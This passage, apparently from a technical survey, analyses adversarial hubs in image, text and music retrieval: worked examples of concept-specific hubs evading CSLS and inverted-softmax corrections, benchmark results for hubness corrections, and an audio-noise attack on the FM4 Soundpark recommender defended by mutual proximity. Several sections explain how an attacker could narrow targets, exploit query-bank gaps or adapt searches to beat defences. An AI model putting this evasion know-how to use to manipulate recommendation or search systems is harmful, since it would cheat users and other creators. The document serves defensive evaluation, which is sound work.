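The weight matters most for universal hubs. Suppose a hub has the same similarity, a, to the user's query and to every bank query. Under the inverted softmax, in logarithmic form, it scores −(log N)/β whatever a is. Under CSLS, with its weight of ½, it scores a − a/2, so any increase in a still raises the score by half as much. The photo in the earlier dog-on-a-beach example scored 0.23 on this scale, so a universal hub would regain first place once its similarity exceeded 0.46. The highest average similarity that any vector can reach with the MS COCO captions is 0.454, so with those numbers CSLS stops a universal hub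 only because the hub can't get quite close enough to the queries.

### A concept-specific hub in numbers

Now suppose an attacker wants a hub to appear only in searches about dogs on beaches. The hub has a similarity of 0.60 to queries on that subject and 0.05 to all others. The relevant photo has a similarity of 0.31 to the user's query, so the hub leads by 0.29. The bank holds four queries, CSLS uses k = 2 and the inverted softmax uses β = 20.

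If none of the four bank queries is about dogs on beaches, the hub has a similarity of 0.05 to each and the photo 0.01. Neither item appears to attract much:

- CSLS gives the hub 2 × 0.60 − 0.05 = 1.15 and the photo 2 × 0.31 − 0.01 = 0.61.
- The inverted softmax gives the hub exp(12) / (4 × exp(1)), about 15,000, and the photo exp(6.2) / (4 × exp(0.2)), about 101.

The hub ranks first under both methods because its excess in general attraction is only 0.04, far below its lead of 0.29. The dynamic inverted softmax might not apply a correction at all.

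Suppose instead that two of the four bank queries are on the subject. The hub has a similarity of 0.60 to both. The photo has a similarity of 0.31 to the first and 0.25 to the second, which might describe a different breed of dog or a different beach. The hub and the photo have the same low similarities as before to the other two queries.

| Correction | Hub | Photo | Hub's lead | Weight × excess | First place |
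|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSLS | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.16 | Hub |
| Inverted softmax | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.31 | Photo |

CSLS measures the hub's attraction well enough, at 0.32 more than the photo's, but subtracts only half of it, so the hub still ranks first. Nearest neighbour normalisation with a weight of 0.75 would also leave the hub first, with a score of 0.15 against the photo's 0.10. In this example, the weight would have to exceed 0.91 to put the photo above the hub.

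The inverted softmax ranks the photo above the hub by a small margin, because the hub matches both subject queries equally well while the photo matches one better than the other. If the photo had a similarity of 0.31 to both, the two items would each score about 0.50, with the hub narrowly ahead. The formula penalises an item for matching many queries but does not measure whether the item is a good answer to them, so a hub that is no broader than the genuine photo receives no larger penalty.

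### The bank's share of queries on the subject

The example's bank is unrealistic because half its queries concern one subject. Adding unrelated queries weakens the inverted softmax, because the photo's many faint similarities start to outweigh its few strong ones, as they did for the MS COCO photo. With two subject queries and β = 20, the hub returns to first place once the bank holds 284 unrelated queries.

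The outcome depends on the share of the bank made up of subject queries. The next table gives the share needed for the photo to win, assuming the photo has a similarity of 0.31 to half of these queries and 0.25 to the other half.

| Correction | Share of the bank needed |
|---|---|
| Subtracting the plain average (centring the query) | 89% |
| Inverted softmax, β = 20 | 0.7% |
| Inverted softmax, β = 50 | About one query in 1.5 million |
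| Nearest neighbour normalisation, weight 0.75 | No share is enough |
| CSLS | No share is enough |

The hub's strong matches are so few that they barely affect the plain average, but a high β gives them most of the weight. Zhang and colleagues aimed some of their concept-specific hubs at caption clusters that held 25 captions each on average, or 0.1% of the total. Under the invented similarities, a hub aimed at such a cluster would survive the inverted softmax at β = 20, even if the bank contained every caption that users would later type, but not at β = 50. Summing only over each item's most similar bank queries would also help at β = 20, since it would drop most of the background. Zhang and colleagues describe querybank normalisation in this form, although Bogolin and colleagues' formula sums over the whole bank.

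These shares depend on the similarities, so they do not predict what a real system would do. Zhang and colleagues attribute the survival of concept-specific hubs in their experiments to a mismatch between the attacker's target queries and the typical queries in the bank. Such a mismatch lets a hub through, but these shares show that a hub can also survive when the bank represents its subject in proportion.

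A randomly sampled bank may contain no queries about a rare subject. If a fraction p of queries concern the subject, a bank of N queries contains none of them with probability (1 − p)^N. Bogolin and colleagues compared corrections using banks of 5,000 queries. A bank of that size would almost always include a subject that accounts for one query in 1,000, but would miss one that accounts for one in 100,000 about 95% of the time. Smith and colleagues sampled even more sparsely, so any given word had less than a 1% chance of being in their sum.

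### Why narrow aim costs the attacker little

A concept-specific hub is no harder to build than a universal one. Zhang and colleagues needed only a small set of captions for each, sometimes little more than 20.

A narrow target also allows higher similarities. The highest average similarity that any vector can have to a group of queries is

√(average similarity over all pairs of queries in the group)

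Zhang and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.219 between ImageBind's text embeddings. The formula turns this into a ceiling of 0.47, close to the 0.454 they measured directly. For a group of related queries with an average similarity of 0.5, the ceiling rises to 0.71. A real picture would stay somewhat below that, since their universal hub reached 0.392 of a possible 0.454, or 86%. The same share of 0.71 is 0.61, about the value in the example. Narrowing the target therefore helps the hub satisfy the survival condition in two ways, by increasing its lead on the queries the attacker wants and by reducing its general attraction.

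Wang and colleagues justify their gallery bank with theorems about a hub that is close to everything. These theorems don't cover a concept-specific hub, which has high similarity to one group and low similarity to nearly everything else. A gallery bank would help against such a hub only to the extent that the bank held items on the same subject.

The attacker gives up breadth, which matters little to a vendor with one product to sell. Someone who wants to reach every user must plant more items. With one hub for each cluster of 25 captions, covering all of MS COCO would take 1,000 planted pictures in a gallery of 5,000, whereas a single universal hub was enough for most captions before the correction. A correction can therefore make broad attacks much harder while leaving narrow attacks nearly as easy as before.

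### Popular items that look like hubs

The fixed total applies to useful items too. If a photo of a sunset is a good answer to all four queries in a bank, with a similarity of 0.31 to each, the inverted softmax gives it 0.25 on every one. A universal hub with a similarity of 0.39 to the same four queries also gets 0.25 on each. From the similarities alone, the formula cannot distinguish a widely relevant item from an adversarial hub.

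The inverted softmax lowers the score of an item that is right for many bank queries relative to one that is right for a single query, even when both match the user's query equally well. If unrelated queries contribute little, the reduction for an item that is right for r queries is (log r)/β. At β = 20, this is 0.055 for three queries and 0.167 for 28, which is more than half of an MS COCO image's average similarity to its own caption. At β = 50, the reduction for 28 queries is 0.067.

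In the bird photographs that Zhang and colleagues used, a natural hub is relevant to 28 queries on average. They point out that when such an image ranks first for 100 queries, only 72 of those results are wrong. A correction based on similarity responds to all 100, including the 28 correct results. The penalty does little harm in that collection, because the gallery holds one image per species and the queries are spread fairly evenly, so every image is right for a similar number of queries. MS COCO is also balanced, with five captions for each image. A shop or a news archive is not, so standard benchmarks may understate this harm.

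The inverted softmax assumes that every item deserves an equal share, as Pan and colleagues' derivation showed. Bogolin and colleagues attribute its earlier use in image and video search to a similar assumption, that each test query has exactly one match in the gallery. Such assumptions can fail in word translation, where one English adjective may be the right translation of both the masculine and feminine forms of an Italian adjective. *A Discriminative Latent-Variable Model for Bilingual Lexicon Induction* (2018) builds one-to-one matching into its model, partly because this suppresses hubs, but acknowledges that the assumption is probably false for languages with many word forms.

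Information from outside the similarities could help. *Density Matching for Bilingual Word Embedding* (2019) criticises CSLS for ignoring how frequent words are, and its modified version, CSLS-D, chose better translations in most cases. A word's frequency isn't the same as the number of words it correctly translates, but it is evidence that CSLS doesn't use. In Pan and colleagues' framework, one could likewise replace the equal shares with expected demand. Giving item g a share b(g) would add (log b(g))/β to its score, so doubling an item's share would raise its score by 0.035 at β = 20. A search company might estimate demand from clicks, but a successful hub also collects clicks, which would increase its share and raise its score.

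### Assumptions that could fail in real systems

The derivations assume that the system has already compared every gallery item with the bank. If it updates these comparisons only once a day, it will not yet have measured a newly planted hub's general attraction. If it treats the missing value as zero, the hub keeps its full similarity while genuine items are still penalised, so the hub does better than it would with no correction.

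The examples also assume a stable relation between the bank and what users type. Interests change with the news and the season, and an attacker can choose a subject that became popular after the company collected the bank. Even with a current bank, similarities vary between queries. A hub that averages 0.60 on its subject will score lower for some queries, where a good photo may outrank it, and higher for others. The examples ignore this variation within each group of queries, which makes the boundary between hubs that survive a correction and hubs that don't look sharper than it would be in practice.

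Finally, the survival condition compares one hub with one relevant item. When the gallery has no good picture of a subject, the hub only needs to outscore poor ones, and a smaller lead is enough. An attacker could search the gallery for such gaps before choosing a subject.

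## What the corrections do to ordinary retrieval

In most published tests without an attacker, hubness corrections improve ordinary searches, because natural hubs push relevant items out of the results. But many of these gains come from calculations that a live search engine couldn't perform. A correction with an unsuitable query bank or a badly chosen setting can also harm the results more than the natural hubs did.

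### CSLS on current models

Alquwayfili, AlMeshal and colleagues (2026), in *MINER*, tested CSLS with three models that embed images and text in a shared space: CLIP, from 2021, and the newer SigLIP and SigLIP 2. They used MS COCO, a second collection of captioned photographs called Flickr30k, and a benchmark of their own called ROCS. ROCS takes crowded photographs from both collections and gives them captions that each name one small object. These are the values of R@1 for relevant images, before and after CSLS with k = 10:

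| Model | MS COCO | Flickr30k | ROCS-COCO | ROCS-Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 36.3% → 42.7% | 64.5% → 72.3% | 29.1% → 34.9% | 32.0% → 37.1% |
| SigLIP | 54.2% → 57.6% | 82.9% → 86.3% | 45.4% → 48.8% | 46.2% → 50.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 56.6% → 59.4% | 83.7% → 86.4% | 47.1% → 50.3% | 48.0% → 52.3% |

CSLS raised R@1 in all twelve tests, by 2.6 to 7.8 points. CLIP gained the most on every collection, but even SigLIP 2 ranked the right image first noticeably more often with CSLS than without it.

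Results were about the same for k = 5, 10 and 20, and about one point lower for k = 1. The drop at k = 1 fits the earlier worked example, where such a small k penalised the photo for being relevant.

A higher R@1 doesn't mean the strongest hubs have gone. On ROCS-COCO, with SigLIP 2, the most popular image appeared in the top ten for 212 of 8,231 captions before CSLS and 182 afterwards. If all images were equally popular, each would appear for about 25. The correction had more effect on the least popular images. The share that never reached a top ten fell from 1.6% to 0.4%. The skewness of k-occurrence fell from 2.35 to 1.80. Most of the benefit to ordinary users therefore seems to come from many small changes in rank, and a benchmark gain is weak evidence of what the same correction would do to one very strong hub.

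CSLS also helps with tasks other than search. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, used it to judge whether two artworks in a collection of 1,799 works by 91 artists are by the same artist. The measure was AUC, the probability that a random pair by one artist scores higher than a random pair by two different artists, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With a model trained to recognise artistic style, CSLS raised the average AUC over 25 random choices of test artists from 0.883 to 0.900, a gain with a 95% confidence interval of 0.014 to 0.020. The AUC also rose from 0.873 to 0.909 with CLIP, from 0.896 to 0.914 with SigLIP, and from 0.789 to 0.831 with DINOv2, a model trained on images alone.

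Hubs explain part of this improvement. Goya's works form an unusually dense cluster in the style model's space, and they were the closest wrong match for several other artists, including Delacroix and Doré. Before correction, the works of 15 of the 91 artists were typically more similar to another artist's works than to one another. CSLS reduced that number to 4. Z-scores based on each artist's own scores left it at 15, because they don't account for how close the other artists are.

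CSLS did not reliably separate artists who paint alike. When Frochte chose the wrong match from the work of the most similar other artist in the test, the AUC with CSLS was 0.738.

### Gains that depend on seeing the test queries

Most of these figures are transductive, meaning that the test queries were also used as the query bank. The program scored each caption using all the other test captions, which a live search engine wouldn't have, and often the caption itself.

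Such a bank also matches the gallery too well. The full set of MS COCO test captions covers every subject in the gallery and gives each image an equal share of the queries, as the inverted softmax assumes. This would rarely be true of a real query log.

Liu and Ye took this approach in 2019, averaging results over galleries of 1,000 MS COCO images. R@1 for finding images from captions rose from 43.9% to 46.7% with the inverted softmax and 47.2% with CSLS. R@1 for finding captions from images rose from 57.8% to 64.2% and 62.4%, respectively. On Flickr30k, caption searches gained only 0.1 points from the inverted softmax and 1.6 from CSLS. These results established that hubs substantially reduce the accuracy of image search, but they don't show how much of that accuracy a working system could recover.

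Two of the methods already described avoid the problem because their banks come from outside the test set. Bogolin and colleagues reported better results with several existing models and on several benchmarks, without retraining. Wang and colleagues reported gains in searches for images, video and sound.

Alquwayfili and colleagues split the test queries in half, scored one half, and computed the CSLS penalties either from that same half or from the other, which served as a separate bank. Over twelve combinations of model and collection, the separate bank did slightly better in seven, and its largest loss was 0.15 points. The gain therefore didn't come from seeing the scored queries in advance. However, the separate bank consisted of captions written for pictures in the same gallery, so the experiment is similar to a company using its own search log and doesn't test a bank from somewhere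 else.

A useful bank can be small when the gallery is small. Huang and Zhu matched recordings of brain activity to 200 pictures. In their main comparison, CSLS with a fixed k raised the share of recordings whose correct picture ranked first from 13.5% to 14.1%, and the share with the correct picture in the top five from 36.8% to 38.1%. When they prepared the system with 50 unlabelled recordings from a new person and tested it on other recordings, it reached 94.8% of the accuracy they obtained with 200. That result reflects both CSLS and whitening the person's recordings. Whitening had the larger effect, raising the top-five share from 30.5% to 36.4%.

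Frochte computed the corrections from the artworks under evaluation, and so limits the claim to scoring a fixed collection. This use is realistic because a museum or research group can have the whole collection before it compares anything. A public search engine has its gallery in advance, but it doesn't know what queries it will receive.

### Differences between corrections

When Alquwayfili and colleagues compared several corrections using SigLIP 2, the choice of formula mattered less than its settings. Their system also compares each caption with five crops of every image. All the rows below include that step, so the uncorrected figures are a little higher than in the first table.

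| Correction | R@1, ROCS-COCO | R@1, ROCS-Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 49.0% |
| Dual-bank normalisation, best setting | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| Nearest neighbour normalisation, best setting | 51.4% | 52.1% |
| Sinkhorn normalisation, τ = 0.02, repeated until stable | 50.7% | 52.7% |
| CSLS, k = 10 | 51.5% | 51.8% |

All four corrections add 2 to 4 points, and they differ by less than 1 point on each benchmark. With about 4,100 captions in the scored half of ROCS-COCO, an R@1 near 50% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Comparisons on the same captions are more precise, but a lead of 0.1 or 0.2 points is still weak evidence that one correction is better than another.

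CSLS and nearest neighbour normalisation nearly tie, as expected from their nearly identical formulas. The CSLS row matches the figures Alquwayfili and colleagues obtained by using the scored queries as the bank. With a separate bank, CSLS reached 51.4% and 52.1%, the same as nearest neighbour normalisation to one decimal place. CSLS had the practical advantage of needing no tuning.

Sinkhorn normalisation was far more sensitive to its settings. Its best R@1 results, 51.8% and 53.5%, were the highest in the table and came from τ = 0.02 with a single round of adjustments. More rounds made it worse. With τ = 0.005 and 50 rounds, R@1 fell to 42.4% and 44.7%, well below the results with no correction. At τ = 0.1, it was also slightly below them. Part of the reason may be that the method assumes every image should get an equal share of the queries, and each further round enforces this more strictly.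 ROCS-COCO has 8,231 captions for 3,248 images, about 2.5 per image, so the images can't all be right for the same number of queries.

The results for querybank normalisation depend on β. On MS COCO, Alquwayfili and colleagues found a small gain when β was 2 or 3. At β = 20, the value Bogolin and colleagues recommend, R@1 fell from 36.3% to 13.1% with CLIP and from 56.6% to 47.4% with SigLIP 2. Alquwayfili and colleagues argue that the exponential formula assumes a range of similarities that these models don't produce, and that a large β lets a handful of bank entries dominate the sum.

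Their own Sinkhorn results make that explanation doubtful. A single Sinkhorn round is closely related to the inverted softmax, with τ = 0.05 corresponding to β = 20. At that setting SigLIP 2 gained about half a point on both ROCS benchmarks, and it did best at τ = 0.02 (β = 50). The explanation also conflicts with the size of the similarities. In SigLIP 2, a ROCS caption averages a similarity of only 0.139 to its own image, compared with 0.311 for MS COCO captions in ImageBind. When similarities are this low, β has to be larger to make a good match stand out from thousands of poor ones. The collapse may therefore come from an implementation detail rather than the inverted softmax itself.

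A value of β that works for one model may fail for another, because the formula multiplies β by the similarities. CSLS and nearest neighbour normalisation with a fixed weight don't have this problem. If a new model halves every similarity, their scores also halve and the ranking stays the same.

### Banks that do not match the gallery

Bogolin and colleagues' example of film descriptions used as a bank for general videos shows how a correction can make rankings worse. Suppose a user searches for "chopping onions", and the right video has a similarity of 0.31 to the query while a wrong one has 0.28. The right video happens to look like a scene from a film, so its similarity to every description in the bank is 0.20, compared with 0.05 for the wrong one. In logarithmic form, leaving out a constant that both share, the inverted softmax gives the right video 0.31 − 0.20 = 0.11 and the wrong one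 0.28 − 0.05 = 0.23. The wrong video moves to first place because the correction penalises the right one for resembling a film, even though the right one attracts no more real queries than any other.

The dynamic inverted softmax often avoids this mistake. If the right video does not rank first for any of the film descriptions, it is outside the activation set, and the search keeps the raw similarities. If it ranks first for even one, the correction applies and the wrong video still ranks first in the search. The reduction in errors is consistent with Bogolin and colleagues' report that the dynamic rule is much more robust than earlier corrections.

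This robustness comes from switching the correction off. When the activation set contains only items that rank first for a bank query, a bank of 5,000 queries can contribute at most 5,000 items. An unsuitable bank contributes far fewer because the same items repeatedly rank first. As the bank becomes less relevant, results approach those of an uncorrected search.

A bank can become unsuitable because the gallery changes. Alquwayfili and colleagues kept the ROCS-COCO captions fixed and added unrelated photographs to the gallery. With SigLIP 2, the gain from CSLS shrank as follows:

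| Images in the gallery | Change in R@1 from CSLS |
|---|---|
| 3,248 | +3.21 points |
| 7,862 | +0.67 points |
| 8,862 | +0.28 points |
| 11,232 | −0.03 points |

The decline was slower with SigLIP and the ROCS-Flickr30k captions, where the gain fell from 3.9 points to 1.9 as the gallery grew from 2,442 images to 11,232.

They suggest that hubs matter less in a larger and more varied gallery. The fixed set of captions could also explain the result. The queries include captions for the original images, which raise those images' penalties. The added images have no captions among the queries, so their penalties don't include this increase, which gives them an advantage over the correct answers. If this is the main cause, adding suitable queries to the bank whenever the gallery grows would restore the gain. An experiment that added captions for the new images could distinguish between the two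 explanations. Until someone runs it, benchmark gains from galleries of a few thousand images are weak evidence about galleries of millions.

### Computing cost

Using a query bank takes little compute. Before the first search, the system has to compare every bank query with every gallery item, which means 5 billion comparisons for a million images and a bank of 5,000 queries. With SigLIP 2, whose vectors have 1,152 numbers, this requires about 6 trillion multiplications, which take a modern graphics processor seconds.

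Storing the full similarity table at two bytes per entry would take 10 gigabytes, more than four times the 2.3 gigabytes that Alquwayfili and colleagues give for the image vectors. CSLS, nearest neighbour normalisation and the plain inverted softmax don't need the stored table, because each uses only one number per item. Those numbers take 2 megabytes. The dynamic inverted softmax also has to record which items are in its activation set.

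During a search, the correction adds one subtraction for each item scored, or one coordinate to a 1,152-dimensional vector. Alquwayfili and colleagues measured an extra 0.32 milliseconds per query, including the time to combine the scores of the cropped images. A large system can find the 25 best images in the usual way and rescore only those. In their tests with a separate bank, this scored at most 0.4 points below CSLS over the full gallery, and sometimes higher.

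Keeping the penalties up to date takes more computation than using them. Each new image requires 5,000 comparisons with the bank, though this is only half a per cent of the work of one exact search through a million images. When the company replaces the bank, it has to repeat all the preparation. Alquwayfili and colleagues recommend taking the bank from past searches and refreshing it periodically.

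Dual-bank normalisation also compares every stored item with the gallery bank, which doubles the preparation work if the two banks are the same size. Sinkhorn normalisation processes the whole similarity table in every round, and adding an item can change the factors of all the others. Once the factors are ready, both methods add as little computation to each search as CSLS does.

Mutual proximity takes more computation because it compares the items with one another. The exact version needs the distance between every pair, so the work grows at least with the square of the collection's size. The 5,000 songs in Hoedt and colleagues' collection have 12.5 million such distances. A million songs have 500 billion, which would take a terabyte to store at two bytes each. Bogolin and colleagues also say that such methods scale quadratically, citing Feldbauer and Flexer's 2019 comparison of hubness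 reduction methods.

Approximations avoid most of this work. Alquwayfili and colleagues note that, in practice, users of mutual proximity fit a standard curve to the distances instead of counting them. If the curve is a normal distribution, the system needs only an average and a standard deviation for each item, and can estimate both from a sample. It then calculates the probability that a random song is farther from x than t is, and the probability that one is farther from t than x is. If it treats the two as independent, it multiplies them to get the score. With a sample of 1,000 songs, a collection of a million needs a billion distances instead of 500 billion, and the number of distances grows in proportion to the size of the collection. The scores are less accurate in the tail of the curve, where the nearest neighbours lie and where a normal distribution may fit badly.

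### When a correction is nearly free

CSLS and nearest neighbour normalisation do the least harm to ordinary retrieval. With k around 10 and a bank of queries aimed at the same gallery, CSLS improved R@1 for all three models that Alquwayfili and colleagues tested, and the one loss in their larger galleries was negligible. Nearest neighbour normalisation should behave the same way at a weight near ½. The inverted softmax, dual-bank and Sinkhorn methods can do as well, but only with a temperature tuned for the model in use. A company with no suitable queries is safer using the dynamic inverted softmax or no correction at all.

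These benchmarks normally count only one image as the right answer to each caption, but other images may fit too. In *MINER*, one author checked 200 ROCS captions by hand and found that 37% also fully described one of the three highest-ranked other images. A correction that replaces one good image with another can therefore appear to help or harm retrieval when the user would notice no difference.

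## Mutual proximity in a music recommender

Researchers linked hubs with attacks on recommender systems well before the work on image and text search. In *Reducing Hubness*, Hara, Suzuki and colleagues (2015) called hubness a cause of vulnerability in recommenders. According to Paper Digest's *SIGIR 2015 Highlights* (2015), they showed that attacks exploit it.

In *On End-to-End White-Box Adversarial Attacks in Music Information Retrieval*, Prinz, Flexer and Widmer (2021) turned ordinary songs into hubs in a real music recommender by adding faint noise to the recordings. A hub appears in many recommendation lists, so it gets more plays and can take revenue from other musicians, which gives uploaders a motive to cheat. Hoedt and colleagues defended the same recommender with mutual proximity, which scores two songs highly only if each is among the other's closest neighbours. They also adapted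 the attack to the defence.

### How the recommender compares songs

The recommender belongs to FM4 Soundpark, an Austrian music site to which users can upload songs. For each song it lists the five others with the most similar timbre, which is the quality that makes a violin and a trumpet sound different on the same note. It works in four steps:

1. Take the middle two minutes of the recording and cut them into overlapping windows of about 46 milliseconds.
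2. Describe each window with 20 numbers, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, that summarise how its energy is spread over low and high frequencies.
3. Fit one multivariate normal distribution to all the windows. It consists of the average of the 20 numbers and a table of how they vary together.
4. Compare the distributions of two songs using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The distribution ignores the order of the windows, so a song played backwards in 46-millisecond pieces would have almost the same description. For songs P and Q with averages μ_P and μ_Q and covariance tables Σ_P and Σ_Q, the divergence is

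KL(P, Q) = ½ [tr(Σ_Q⁻¹ Σ_P) + (μ_Q − μ_P)ᵀ Σ_Q⁻¹ (μ_Q − μ_P) − 20 + ln(det Σ_Q / det Σ_P)]

The second term grows as the averages move apart, and the other terms together grow as the spreads differ more. Two identical distributions have a divergence of 0.

The divergence between two songs depends on which comes first. For example, if each window had one number instead of 20, and the songs had the same average but standard deviations of 1 and 2, the divergence would be 0.32 in one direction and 0.81 in the other. Hoedt and colleagues use a symmetrised version, which combines the two directions into one distance.

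This recommender has strong natural hubs. In a collection of 15,750 Soundpark songs, Prinz and colleagues found 644 songs that each appeared in more than 25 lists, although the average is always five. Another 5,631 songs, more than a third of the collection, appeared in none.

### The attack without a defence

The attacker knows how the recommender works and which songs it holds. To promote a song x, the attacker picks an existing hub t and looks for noise δ that minimises

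‖δ‖² + α KL(x + δ, t)

The first term keeps the noise quiet, the second brings the song's timbre closer to the hub's, and α sets the balance between the two. The method also limits how much any single audio sample can change. A hub is already close to many songs, so a song with nearly the same distribution becomes close to them too.

Prinz and colleagues aimed each song at the nearest hub. Aiming at a random hub or at the largest one gave no significant improvement. The search ran for at most 500 steps, and every ten steps it checked whether the song had become a hub.

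With a threshold of 25 lists, the attack turned 40.5% of the songs into hubs, which appeared in 48.5 lists on average. With a threshold of 125 lists, it succeeded for 14.2% of the songs, which appeared in 183 lists on average. Songs that did not reach the threshold still usually appeared in more lists than before. With the lower threshold, the attack raised the k-occurrence of 91.9% of the songs that had previously appeared in no list.

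Without a defence, the attack brought 2,206 of the 5,000 songs (44.1%) in Hoedt and colleagues' collection to their threshold of at least 25 lists.

These successes can't all have happened in the same catalogue. Five thousand lists of five songs have 25,000 places, enough for at most 1,000 hubs with 25 places each. The 44.1% is therefore the share of songs that an attacker could promote one at a time, with the rest of the catalogue unchanged. It doesn't show what would happen if many uploaders attacked at once and competed for the same lists.

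### How audible the noise is

Both studies measure the noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(power of the original recording / power of the added noise)

A higher value means quieter noise. At 40 decibels the recording has 10,000 times the power of the noise, at 20 decibels it has 100 times the power, and at 0 decibels the two have equal power.

In the listening examples that Prinz and colleagues published, many of them of single instruments, the noise is usually inaudible at around 40 decibels or sounds like a faint hiss in quiet passages. It is audible at about 16 decibels and obvious at −8, though the instrument is still recognisable. At −25, nothing meaningful remains. Their attack on the recommender averaged about 39 decibels whatever the threshold, so most of the promoted songs would have sounded nearly normal.

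Songs that still became hubs under mutual proximity sounded worse. Hoedt and colleagues report a noticeably lower average SNR for them, so the attacker had to add louder noise. SNR is only a rough guide to what people hear, because the ear notices some frequencies more than others and loud music can mask noise. The average also covers only the songs that became hubs, and few did under mutual proximity.

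### Attacks on the defended recommender

An oblivious attack is designed without regard to the defence in place, while an adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence to try to survive it. Hoedt and colleagues tried three versions of the attack that took the defence into account to different degrees.

| Recommender | Attack | Songs that became hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Original attack | 44.1% |
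| Mutual proximity | Same objective, but the search stops only when the song is a hub in the defended recommender | 2.5% |
| Mutual proximity | The search optimises an approximation of mutual proximity | 0.4% |
| Mutual proximity | The search has no limit on audible noise | 5.7% |

The attack on the undefended recommender promoted 2,206 songs. The three other attacks promoted about 125, 20 and 285, so even the most successful of them promoted only about an eighth as many.

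The fall makes sense, because moving a song close to a hub creates mostly the one-sided matches that mutual proximity penalises.

Hoedt and colleagues also tested mutual proximity as a repair, applying it after the attack had created 2,206 hubs in the undefended recommender. With the correction on, 2,193 of them (99.4%) were no longer hubs. The site's operator wouldn't need to know which songs an attacker had altered, because the correction applies the same formula to every pair of songs. The altered songs would stay in the catalogue and could still appear in the recommendation lists of songs they really resemble.

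The repair figure overstates how well the defence works because it comes from an oblivious attack, one that doesn't take the defence into account. Only 13 of the old hubs survived, but about 125 songs became hubs when the attacker kept the same objective and continued until the defended recommender gave the desired result. An attacker who can see the new recommendations could change the stopping condition this way in a few lines of code.

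### Recommendations without an attack

Mutual proximity also improved the ordinary recommendations. The share of songs that appeared in no recommendation list fell from 33.3% (about 1,665 songs) to 8.2% (about 410). Every place a hub lost in these lists went to another song.

The correction raised retrieval accuracy, a measure of how well the recommended songs match the song they are based on, from 43.7% to 47.7%. This gain is similar to those from CSLS in image search. A music site would therefore have good reason to use the correction even if nobody attacked it, and would not have to give up accuracy for any protection it gained.

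### Whether the attack or the defence explains the low figures

The most puzzling result is the 0.4%. An attacker who optimises against the defence should do at least as well as one who only checks for success against it, since any noise the second finds is also available to the first. Yet the attack that only checked for success turned about 125 songs into hubs, while the one optimised against mutual proximity turned only about 20. If both had the same noise limit, the optimised attack must have missed at least about 105 vulnerable songs.

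This pattern is a familiar warning sign of gradient masking. These attacks follow a gradient, which indicates how a small change to each audio sample would affect the objective. A defence masks the gradient when it makes it zero, tiny or misleading without removing the inputs that would fool the system. The search then stalls, and the system looks more robust than it is. An attacker can still succeed by getting search directions from elsewhere, such as an undefended copy. The attack that reached 2.5% worked similarly, following the gradient of the original distance and using the defended recommender only to decide when to stop.

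Hoedt and colleagues do not discuss gradient masking, but the formula for mutual proximity makes it plausible. The exact version counts songs. A very small change to a recording usually doesn't change the order of any distances, so the count stays the same and the gradient is zero. When the order does change, the score jumps by 1/5,000. The attacker therefore has to replace the count with a smooth approximation.

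If this is the normal-curve version of mutual proximity, its slope is steepest for two songs at an average distance from each other. The slope is about 90 times smaller when their distance is three standard deviations above or below the average. The attacker therefore has little guidance at the start if the song is far from its target, and little again once the song gets close.

A weak gradient matters more when the search also penalises noise. Each step of Prinz and colleagues' attack adds the gradient of the noise penalty to α times the gradient of the distance, and uses only the sign of the total for each sample. If the distance gradient is tiny, the penalty determines the sign and the search removes the noise it has just added. A larger α would help, but one chosen for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit, could be far too small for a score that never exceeds 1.

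The objective may also have been poorly chosen. Suppose the search raises a song's mutual proximity to one existing hub. Once the two songs are each other's nearest neighbours, the score can go no higher, even though the song has entered only the hub's list and needs to enter 24 more. Minimising the original distance doesn't have this problem, because the song can keep getting closer to the hub and to the hub's many neighbours.

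The attack without a noise limit gives another reason to suspect the search. With no limit of any kind, an attacker could replace any song with a slightly altered copy of the natural hub that still appeared in 35 lists after the correction. The copy should enter many of the same lists, so in principle almost any song could become a hub or something close to one, yet the search succeeded for only 5.7%. This argument is weaker if the attack kept its separate cap on the change to each sample. It is also evidence of a failure of the search rather than of a practical danger of the same size, because the copy is a different song from the one it replaces.

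The experiment therefore shows that at least 5.7% of the songs could become hubs under mutual proximity, some of them with audible damage, but it doesn't set an upper limit. A better test could start from the noise that the original objective finds and refine it against mutual proximity. Another could use a search without gradients, which tries changes and keeps those that increase the song's k-occurrence. If the attack's success rate stayed near 5% in both tests, the case for the defence would be much stronger.

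### Other attacks the experiment leaves open

The search stopped after 500 steps. Two minutes of audio at the recommender's sampling rate contain about 2.6 million samples, and an attacker who needs to promote only one song could run the search for days. More steps might not help if the gradient is close to zero, but they could help the attack that follows the original distance, whose gradient is still usable.

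Targeting an existing hub is better suited to attacking the undefended recommender than the defended one. Under mutual proximity, an attacker might do better to target a tight group of about 25 similar songs, the musical counterpart of a concept-specific hub. The new song would still have to compete with the other members of the group for a place in each song's top five.

The threshold of 25 hides smaller gains. A song that rises from no lists to 20 counts as a failed attack, although it then appears four times as often as the average song. The earlier attack on the undefended recommender raised the k-occurrence of most songs, including many that didn't become hubs. Comparing every song's k-occurrence before and after the attack would show whether mutual proximity also prevents these smaller gains or only keeps songs below the threshold. Because the correction spreads recommendations more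 evenly, appearing in 20 lists probably also ranks a song higher in the catalogue than it would without the correction.

All the attacks add noise to a finished recording. *MAIA* (2025) distinguishes noise-based attacks on music systems, including the one by Prinz and colleagues, from semantic-based attacks. A change of tempo or instrumentation can alter every sample and still sound like music, so SNR would be a poor measure of how much it harms the sound. Uploaders are free to make such changes to their own songs, since listeners have never heard an original to compare them with.

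Hoedt and colleagues present mutual proximity as a new defence against attacks on recommenders that work in high-dimensional spaces. This claim is wider than protection for one music site, and it has some basis. Mutual proximity needs only distances, however they were computed, and hubs arise under many distance measures. Hubs also occur in recommenders that compare listening or purchase histories instead of sound.

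However, this evidence comes from one recommender, which uses a fixed, hand-designed description of timbre instead of a neural encoder like those in the image and text searches described earlier. The ImageBind attack showed that small changes to an input can move a neural embedding a long way, so an attacker might be able to place an item among chosen neighbours more precisely in those searches than in this recommender. The recommender also uses its songs as queries, so the result doesn't show how well mutual proximity would work in a search for pictures by caption, which would need a query bank.

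## Image hubs against querybank normalisation and centring

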